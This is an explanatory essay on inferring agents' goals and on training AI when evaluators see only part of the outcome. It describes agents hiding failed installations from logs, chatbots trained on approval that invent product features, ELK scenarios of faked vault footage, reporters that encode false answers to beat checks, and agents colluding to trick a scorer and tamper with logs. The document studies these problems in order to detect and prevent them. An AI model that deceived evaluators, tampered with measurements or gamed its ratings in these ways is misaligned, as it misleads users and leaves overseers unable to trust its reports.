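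One response is to infer such values from a person's other values. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, accepts that people care about much more than their actions can show, but argues that an observer can predict the rest because people's values have a rational structure. Someone who gives money to distant strangers probably also cares about strangers her money cannot reach. This seems right about most donors, but the inference relies on what people are usually like, since a donor who cared only about people she could help would give the same amounts.

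### The cure and the taste

Ruth and Omar both buy a herb that costs 2. Ruth thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of curing her illness, and a cure is worth 10 to her. Omar doesn't think it cures anything, but he likes taking it, and the pleasure is worth 6 to him. Each would buy the herb at any price below 6, so an observer could not tell them apart even by varying the price.

Now suppose a clinical trial tests the herb, and its verdict is right nine times out of ten whether or not the herb works. Ruth updates by Bayes' rule:

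| | Ruth's probability of a cure | Value to Ruth | Value to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0.60 | 6.0 | 6 |
| After an unfavourable verdict | 0.14 | 1.4 | 6 |
| After a favourable verdict | 0.93 | 9.3 | 6 |

If the trial's verdict is unfavourable, Ruth stops buying the herb and Omar continues. If it is favourable, Ruth would still buy the herb at a price of 8 and Omar would not. Their goals match on every history without a trial but differ on histories with one. An observer who can change what people believe can therefore distinguish goals that look identical to one who only watches.

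The observer also has to know that the evidence changed Ruth's belief. If she distrusts the researchers, she may keep buying the herb, and her behaviour will look just like Omar's. The method works only for testable goals. If Ruth took the herb to please a god, no trial could give her a reason to stop.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The observer in this example knew what Ruth believed, but an observer usually has to infer beliefs as well as goals. Someone who will pay up to 6 for the herb may believe it has a 60 per cent chance of producing a cure they value at 10, or a 30 per cent chance of producing one they value at 20.

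Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Most earlier methods assumed that the agent could see the state of the world, so Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, extended it to POMDPs. If the agent's beliefs about how the world works may also be wrong, the unknowns outnumber the data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for an agent with |S| states and |A| actions, the rewards, beliefs and discount factor together contain 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknown numbers, while the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1). With 10 states and 3 actions, 321 unknowns would have to be inferred from 20 numbers.

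Researchers therefore need a behavioural model, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Such a model might say, for example, that the agent usually picks the best action by its own lights and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Inverse planning runs the model backwards:

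P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) · P(beliefs, desires)

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people infer each other's minds in this way. In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch at a food truck. He can see a Korean truck nearby, but a building hides a second parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this path judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although the animation showed none.

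One path can be evidence about both a belief and a desire, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose an observer thinks the student is equally likely to prefer Mexican or Korean food, and equally likely to expect a Mexican truck behind the building or not. The student walks past the Korean truck with probability 0.9 if he both prefers Mexican food and expects the Mexican truck, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. When he walks past, the probability of that combination rises from 0.25 to 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. The probability that he prefers Mexican food and the probability that he expects the truck each rise from 0.5 to 0.83.

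Baker and colleagues' full model is a POMDP that also represents what the student can see from each position and gives each step a small cost. They compared its output with the average judgments of 16 people on 73 scenarios, and did the same for three simpler models. The table gives the correlations:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student already knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
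| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rule based only on the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The movement rule matched people's judgments about beliefs roughly as well as the full model did, so the evidence for the full model is that it matched judgments about both beliefs and desires. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the student's path made no sense for a rational agent. And because the student was a triangle on a screen, with no actual beliefs or desires, the experiment shows how people infer mental states but not how accurately they do so.

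To measure the accuracy of an inference method, researchers need an agent whose beliefs and rewards they already know. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears unseen, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether there is any inside. Food gives a reward of 1, pressing a button to open a box reduces the reward by 0.3, and each step of travel reduces it by 0.2. The animal acts almost optimally given its beliefs, but some of those beliefs are wrong. For example, it thinks food appears in the first box with probability 0.2 per step, when the true probability is 0.15.

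Wu and colleagues used 5,000 steps of the animal's observations and actions to estimate the beliefs and costs that made its behaviour most likely. The estimates were close, but they overstated how often the animal expected food to appear and understated how often it expected food to disappear. These errors should have made the estimated animal press the button more, but the method also overestimated the cost of pressing, which offset them. A simulated animal with the estimated values behaved much like the original. Wu and colleagues attribute the error to limited data and expect more data to reduce it. Even so, an animal that expects more food and has a higher cost of pressing can behave much like one that expects less food and has a lower cost.

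*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to tasks with continuous movement and again tests it on a simulated agent. In both studies, the method started with the right general structure of the task and correctly assumed that the agent was nearly rational. Inferring goals from the behaviour of real people is harder. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the relationship between human preferences and behaviour as practically impossible to capture fully in a simple model.

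### When the agent may be irrational

An observer could try to infer an agent's irrationality along with its preferences, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that includes all the person's biases and turns a reward function into a policy. The pair has to satisfy p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy.

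Any reward function can satisfy this equation, because one possible planner ignores its input and always returns π. The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. They then show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Applied to Alice and her donations against malaria, these are:

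- Alice wants nothing, and her planner makes her do what she does regardless.
- Alice wants only to perform each action that she in fact performs, and her planner always picks the most rewarding action.
- Alice wants *not* to perform each of those actions, and her planner always picks the least rewarding one.

The proof starts with the simplest pair that fits. A program that outputs this pair can also output Alice's policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more instructions convert the policy into any of the three absurd pairs. Each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

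A similar argument shows that simplicity cannot separate a sensible explanation from its reverse. Suppose that Alice wants people to survive malaria and is fairly good at choosing ways to help. A second explanation reverses the sign of her reward function, so that she wants them to die, and gives her a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before acting on it. The two reversals cancel, so this explanation predicts the same behaviour, and the program that encodes it is barely longer. A helper that accepted it would try to spread malaria.

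More observation would not reveal Alice's goal, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Their result therefore covers experiments like the herb trial. Ruth stopped buying the herb when she learned it did not work, so the observer concluded that she had wanted a cure. That conclusion assumes that people stop using means they believe to be useless, which their choices alone cannot prove.

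Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a technical weakness in the theorem. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and in a language that encodes the sensible explanation as a single digit, that explanation would be the simplest. They restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but someone who picked a language to favour the sensible explanation would already be assuming which explanation is right.

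They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is *more* complex than the absurd ones, because human biases are intricate and people disagree about what is rational. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and an explanation of someone's behaviour would have to include such details. If the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation could be as simple as the absurd ones, but simplicity would still not favour it over its reverse.

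Knowing that Alice cares about malaria helps an observer predict what she will do next, but an absurd explanation of her behaviour can make identical predictions. It can include a calculation of what someone who cared about malaria would do, with those actions then labelled as whatever Alice happens to want.

Another possible reply is to treat apparent irrationality as the best use of limited time and brainpower, which would rule out many strange planners. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

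They argue that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely judge each other's preferences and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. The theorem is therefore compatible with successful inference, but it rules out inferring rewards from behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone. Any successful method must also rely on assumptions that the behaviour did not supply.

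### Inferring beliefs when the goals are known

Behaviour is much easier to interpret when the observer knows what the agent is trying to do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about the effects of serving in different directions. This was possible because the researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win.

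Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove a general result of this kind for agents that follow instructions. Their agent takes a goal as input, such as reaching one state and then another, and returns a policy. Suppose that, for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then use its choices to estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

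√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a lever opens a door. Before pulling the lever 100 times, the agent has to choose whether to aim for more than k openings or for k or fewer. If a competent agent switches from one goal to the other when k is around 30, the observer can infer, without touching the lever, that it probably opens the door about 30 per cent of the time.

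If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for an agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.01 for one that can handle 5,001. An agent that only pursues the immediate next state may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it can choose the best action without representing them. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though their agents failed completely at some goals.

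This theorem recovers how the environment actually works, which a competent agent must have learned. A variant instead assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, and recovers that model even if it is inaccurate. An observer might use this variant to learn an agent's beliefs, then use those beliefs to interpret what the agent does when nobody has given it a goal.

The theorem covers only environments that the agent can fully observe. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables to be equally flexible when it sees only part of the world. Even a complete account of the agents' beliefs would not distinguish the three agents in the sealed coin case, because they all have the same beliefs.

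### Evidence beyond ordinary choices

The agent that hopes for heads could say so. If nobody can build a lever, its word may be the only evidence an outsider can get. But speaking is also an action with consequences, and a person who wants her listeners to think well of her may say that she hopes a stranger is happy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. People can also judge only what the questioner thinks to describe, which causes further problems when developers train machines on those judgments.

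Stated aims can still help researchers interpret behaviour. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, people and monkeys performed a balancing task that they could approach in different ways. The researchers simulated how a subject would move under each of two objectives. They then told people which objective to use and confirmed that they could identify it from the movements, before applying the method to monkeys, which they could neither ask nor instruct. The method requires monkeys and people with the same objective to move in similar ways, and it can separate two objectives only if they lead to different movements.

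What people try to find out is also evidence of their goals. Before the herb trial, Ruth expects to gain 6 − 2 = 4 from buying the herb. If she waits for the verdict and buys only if it is favourable, she expects 0.54 × 10 − 0.58 × 2 = 4.24. She would therefore pay up to 0.24 for the trial, while Omar would pay nothing, so an observer could distinguish them before the results arrive. Baker and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the student looked behind the building, people could infer how he ranked all three trucks, but when he went straight to the Korean one, they learned little about how he ranked the other two. Curiosity can complicate this evidence, as it may have in the empathic-joy experiments.

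Lena wants to feel sure that she has been cured, and an observer cannot distinguish her from Ruth by how the two seek information. Suppose Lena's confidence always follows the evidence and full confidence is worth 10 to her. Her satisfaction after any history is then 10 times the probability of a cure, which is also Ruth's expected utility. Their goals are behaviourally equivalent, so Lena also buys the herb, stops after an unfavourable verdict and would pay up to 0.24 for the trial.

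To tell them apart, someone has to offer a way to gain confidence without evidence. Suppose a doctor offers a free drug that leaves the illness untouched but convinces the patient that it has gone. Lena should take the drug, but Ruth should refuse it because it would stop her looking for a real cure. Refusal is therefore good evidence that a person wants more than reassurance, provided she understands the offer. A similar test would not work for the sealed coin, because an agent that wants heads and an agent that doesn't care have equally little use for a false report that the coin landed heads.

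Inspecting an agent's internal states could add to the evidence from its behaviour. Xaq Pitkow says he and his colleagues trained an artificial neural network on a version of the foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, then found activity inside it that corresponded to those beliefs. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, he explains that researchers can compare how inferred thoughts and the brain's representations of them change over time. If the two change in parallel, the brain activity also supports the behavioural model.

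Finding a goal this way is harder than finding a belief. An inspector might discover that one agent represents the sealed coin and another doesn't, which would be some evidence that only the first cares about it. To tell whether that agent hopes for heads or dreads it, the inspector would need to know how hopes and fears normally affect the rest of the system, perhaps from cases where the agent can act on them. An agent may have no separate representation of the people it will never meet, so the inspector would have to find a general concern for people and work out whom it covers.

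## Training artificial agents when the evaluator cannot see the outcome

Developers who train an artificial agent usually know what they want it to achieve, but may not be able to see whether it succeeds. For example, a program that answers medical questions should leave people healthier, but the person who rates its answers sees only the answers. This rater is an evaluator, a person or system whose judgments developers use to train or assess an agent.

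The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An evaluator compares two samples of the agent's work and picks the one that seems better. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which work the evaluator will prefer. The developers train the agent to produce work that the reward model scores highly. No step measures the outcome, so the agent learns to raise the evaluator's estimate of it.

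In a monitored decision process, the agent receives either its true reward or a blank. Evaluators who can't see the outcome usually give a rating anyway, so the agent may receive a wrong rating when a blank would have been more accurate.

### Feedback from partial observations

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical model of this problem. Let s be a whole sequence of states, and let G(s) be its return, the total reward over the sequence. An evaluator who sees everything prefers s to another sequence s′ with probability

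P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β · [G(s) − G(s′)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better sequence. If β is 1, the evaluator picks a sequence that is better by 1 about 73 per cent of the time, and one that is better by 3 about 95 per cent. The choice probabilities therefore determine the difference in return between any two sequences. With enough comparisons, the reward model can recover G up to an added constant, and the constant does not change which policy is best.

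Now suppose the evaluator sees only a sequence of observations, o, and has a belief B(s | o) about what happened. The evaluator can only compare expected returns:

(B·G)(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s)

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β · [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

Standard training treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. If each state always produces the same observation, the reward model learns

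G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

where O(s) is what the evaluator sees when s happens. Training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs. The developers wanted the policy with the highest average G, or J.

The formula for (B·G)(o) resembles effective reward, which an agent can safely use in place of a hidden reward. But the proof of that result assumes that the history records the agent's own actions. The evaluator's observations may omit some of those actions, so the correct belief about what happened depends on the agent's policy. J_obs would equal J if the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, but Lang and colleagues regard this as unrealistic.

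### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a sequence:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Let E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) be the averages of these errors when the agent follows policy π. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing π with a reference policy, here the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The evaluator overestimates π more than the reference policy, and π has a higher J_obs.
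- **Overjustification.** The evaluator underestimates π less than the reference policy, but π has a lower J.

Overjustification is less obviously a fault, because the agent gives the evaluator more accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student spends the whole hour explaining it, the adviser will know more about the work, but they will have no time to plan.

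They prove that if training selects a policy that is not truly best, and the best policy does not maximise J_obs, then the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. The reason is simple. The difference between estimated and true return is always the overestimate minus the underestimate, so for any policy

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

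The definitions do not refer to intentions. An agent can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without representing the evaluator's beliefs, because training may simply have strengthened actions that led to high ratings.

### Hiding a failed installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent first installs a driver, for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install a second package, CUDA. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the second installation with a command that suppresses error messages. If that installation fails, the log doesn't show the failure, and hiding it from the user subtracts a further r.

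A log that shows only the driver therefore has two explanations. Either the agent stopped after installing the driver, for a return of 1, or it hid a failure, for a return of −4 − r. If the evaluator gives the second explanation a probability of p_H, the estimated return is

(1 − p_H) · 1 + p_H · (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

A failure that appears in the log has a return of −4, and the evaluator knows it. Hiding the failure gets a better rating if 1 − p_H(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

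p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

The agent gains by hiding failures unless the evaluator puts a high enough probability on a silent log meaning a hidden failure. That probability must be at least five-sixths if r is 1, but only one half if r is 5.

The following table gives the average returns for two cases, both with r = 1. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 0.5. In the second, CUDA installs successfully one time in ten and the suspicion is 0.9.

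| What the agent does after installing the driver | True return, first case | Estimated return, first case | True return, second case | Estimated return, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to try CUDA and log any error, but training selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, since the evaluator overestimates the selected policy by 1.5 on average. The evaluator's suspicion of 0.5 might have been reasonable if half of the logs that show only the driver came from agents that had stopped there. But the correct suspicion is 1 once the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, because every such log then comes from a hidden failure.

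In the second case, installing CUDA is not worth trying, so the agent should stop. But the evaluator is so suspicious that it takes stopping as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore leads to overjustification, in which the agent openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure at least proves that the agent hid nothing.

Making the evaluator more suspicious does not fix the second case. Hiding errors produces either the same log as stopping or a log that shows a success, so on average it always looks better than stopping. Standard training cannot find the best policy when the chance of success is above zero but below one third.

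In a similar example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package whose default settings log only errors. A log that shows only Python could mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent never tried to install it. If the evaluator is trusting, the agent can skip NumPy and still get some credit for installing it. If the evaluator is sceptical, the agent uses a setting that produces a long log, which the evaluator would prefer not to read.

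### When the true return can be recovered

Part of the problem is that standard training ignores what the evaluator could not see. Suppose the developers know exactly what the evaluator sees and believes, and use this to interpret the choices. Lang and colleagues prove that the evaluator's choices then fit another return function G̃ if and only if

G̃(s) = G(s) + G′(s) + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation, and it must be possible to produce G′ by assigning rewards to individual states. If the only such G′ is zero everywhere, the choices determine the true return up to a constant. Otherwise some ambiguity remains, however many comparisons the evaluator makes. As with goals that lead to the same behaviour, the evaluator would make the same choices with either return function.

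In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices do not determine the value of each kind of success. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the agent suppressed errors. Both kinds of success are actually worth 11, but the evaluator would make the same choices if success with errors suppressed were worth 41 and ordinary success were worth 1, since 0.25 × 41 + 0.75 × 1 = 11. A reward model could learn those values even if it correctly represented how the evaluator chooses, and it would then train the agent to suppress errors.

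The NumPy example does not have this ambiguity. Other logs have only one explanation, and together they determine the value of installing Python and stopping. The training system can then use the evaluator's rating of the unclear log to calculate the value of a quiet success.

In 2024, Lang and colleagues ran small experiments with simulated evaluators, testing two examples in two settings each. Standard training found the best policy in none of the four settings. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory left the return ambiguous in that setting.

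This method requires the developers to know the evaluator's beliefs. If the evaluator's choices leave no ambiguity about the return, a small mistake about those beliefs causes only a small error in inferring it. But real people do not have probabilities for every state of a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only people's expectations about the features that matter to them.

### Rating advice after its consequences

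Developers could instead let evaluators see more before rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that give shopping advice, which customers often rate before they find out whether it was good. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, but if it falsely claims that one model has 8K resolution, the customer buys it and leaves happy.

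An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, b(s | z) the customer's belief about the state of the world, and EU(s, z) the expected utility of what follows if s is the actual state. Then

value in foresight = Σ_s b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

The chatbot can raise this value by making the customer more optimistic, which changes b. Liang and colleagues therefore replace the customer's belief with probabilities P_W from a separate model of the world:

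value in hindsight = Σ_s P_W(s) · EU(s, z)

The customer's state of mind still affects what they buy, but it no longer affects the prediction of how well the purchase will turn out. The model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator gives a rating after seeing the simulation. Liang and colleagues call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

The simulation can favour the truth even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose that buying a suitable television scores 1, buying an unsuitable one scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. If the simulation is right about whether the television has 8K resolution 80 per cent of the time, falsely claiming that it does scores 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 on average, while telling the truth scores 0. The truth scores higher as long as the simulation is right more than half the time. If the customer instead rated the chatbot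 before leaving the shop, the false claim could score up to 1.

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on simulated conversations about shopping, restaurants and university courses. A larger model simulated both the customer and the world. For each task, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and tested the trained models on 1,200 further scenarios. In the shopping task, utility was −1 if the purchase failed the customer's requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

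With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose throughout training while their true utility fell, eventually below zero. The chatbot learned to invent or exaggerate good features and play down bad ones. Satisfaction and utility rose together when the feedback was given in hindsight.

They also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each of ten shopping scenarios had 20 participants, ten for each chatbot. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and all participants rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the item, which gave a measure of regret.

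| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before learning the outcome, participants were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. But those who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have done better on average by buying nothing. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility, while ratings of the other chatbot did.

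The study measured satisfaction rather than persuasion, but it suggests that training on approval can make bad advice as convincing as good advice. Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Wen and colleagues and by Denison and colleagues, as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators have limited time or see only part of an agent's work. The 2025 results add a direct comparison with feedback given after the consequences.

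The human study did not include a chatbot without either kind of training, so it does not show how far immediate feedback lowered utility from its starting point. The researchers also assigned participants their requirements, so participants may have cared less about a missing feature than real buyers would.

Liang and colleagues also looked for effects outside shopping. On a set of tests for false or invented answers, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback averaged 0.43, and the version trained on hindsight feedback averaged 0.50. These differences are much smaller than those in the shopping study, but neither version was trained for these tests.

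Hindsight feedback works when consequences are delayed but recognisable. A customer learns a television's resolution by watching it. If the chatbot lied about how long the television would last, the simulation would have to cover years of use to reveal the lie, and if it lied about factory conditions, the customer might never find out. Liang and colleagues also warn that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of cause and effect.

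### A diamond in a vault

Waiting does not help if the agent can also control what the evaluator sees later. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical artificial agent that guards a diamond in a vault. People cannot follow how the agent operates its many devices, but they can watch the room through a camera.

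The agent chooses its actions using a predictor, a program trained to predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the agent searches for actions that lead to such footage. Most of these actions might protect the diamond, but others might let a thief replace it with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. That would work like a delusion box, except that it would control what the evaluator sees rather than what the agent sees.

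Christiano and colleagues think more cameras would help, but they do not want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable agent might find plans that fool every camera, and people would have to keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

To predict the footage correctly, however, the predictor has to account for the thief and the picture. Its calculations must therefore contain the information that the diamond is gone, even if the predicted footage does not show it. The problem of getting a model to report such information is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

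The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an addition to the predictor that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply the correct answers when they understand what happened, for instance when a weaker agent operated the vault and any tampering was clumsy. The developers hope the reporter will also answer correctly when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice.

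Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to compute what a person who saw them would conclude.

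| What happens | Does the footage look normal? | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage perfectly | Yes | No | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two cases with confidence. The two reporters give the same answers in those cases, so training does not favor either reporter. Their answers differ in the third case, where people need the answer most.

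Christiano and colleagues do not claim that training would produce the simulator. It might be easier for a reporter to use what the predictor has already worked out than to calculate what a person would believe. But the training labels come from people, so a program that predicts human conclusions is in one sense doing exactly what it is trained to do. Mistakes in the labels would also favour the simulator. If people wrongly said the diamond was safe in 20 of 10,000 training cases, a perfect human simulator would match all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator would miss 20.

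The direct translator also depends on a correspondence between the predictor's variables and the person's. Specifying that correspondence would require solving a version of the pointers problem. The correspondence is fairly clear for a diamond's location, since both models are about the same physical object, but the reporter can fit the training data without using it.

### A proposed fix and its counterexample

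In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them by strategy and gives a counterexample to each strategy.

One strategy starts from two situations with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. The human simulator must give the same answer in both because it uses only the actions and the footage, from which a person could not tell the situations apart. The direct translator gives different answers, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the footage stays the same.

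In the counterexample, the reporter varies its answers at random. Suppose a person who saw the footage would be 90 per cent sure the diamond was safe. The reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and answer "no" about one time in ten. Its answers would then vary between situations with identical footage, and it would earn the reward. But it would be no more likely to answer "no" when the diamond was gone.

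A better version rewards answers that help another program with a task such as working out the predictor's internal state. Random answers are less useful for that. But if people are unsure about many of the questions, the reporter can use its answers as a code, answering falsely in a pattern that the other program has learned to read. The center awarded prizes to proposals that prevented the simpler codes, but it could still imagine more complicated codes that would get past those proposals.

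These counterexamples show failures that are possible but not necessarily typical. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any strategy that failed in a situation they could coherently describe. A developer who would accept a method that usually works might still want to test some of the rejected strategies.

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected to make significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Lang and colleagues still called the problem unsolved in 2024. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl (2026) argues with formal proofs that it cannot be solved, even if feedback is perfect during training. In the vault example, perfect feedback could fail to help because correct labels for the first two cases in the table fit both reporters equally well.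 An impossibility proof applies only to methods that satisfy its assumptions, so developers may still succeed with extra information, such as knowledge of how the predictor works internally.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Measurement tampering occurs when an agent changes the readings that evaluators rely on without producing the outcome those readings normally indicate. In the installation example, by contrast, the agent only leaves something out, and the log contains no false entries. Lang and colleagues assume in their model that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world. They point out that this excludes agents that report on their own work, such as one that manages a person's savings and falsely claims they are growing.

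The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to detect tampering without training a reporter to answer questions. The method would distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to. In ordinary cases, the model predicts footage of a diamond because it predicts that a diamond will be there. If it reaches the same prediction about the footage in a very different way, that is a reason to suspect tampering, even if nobody can tell what the difference means. An unfamiliar plan that involves no tampering could also produce such a difference, so the detector may raise false alarms.

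To test a detector, developers need cases of tampering that they know about from another source. They might keep one camera that the agent cannot affect and never use it in training. But a good average result on such cases can be misleading if the agent searches through many plans.

Suppose 1,000 plans would produce footage of a safe diamond, and 20 of them involve tampering. A detector catches 90 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest plans. It therefore rejects 18 of the 20 tampering plans and 49 of the 980 honest ones, leaving 933 plans, 2 of which involve tampering. Picking at random from these, as Everitt and colleagues suggested for corrupt rewards, would keep the risk of choosing a tampering plan to about 0.2 per cent. But if faked footage looks slightly better than real footage, an agent that picks the best-looking plan will choose one of the two that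 involve tampering.

Developers need to know how often an agent tampers on a fixed set of tasks, and also what it does when it can interfere with its own evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, that investigated a security test from July 2026. The agents worked together for days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.
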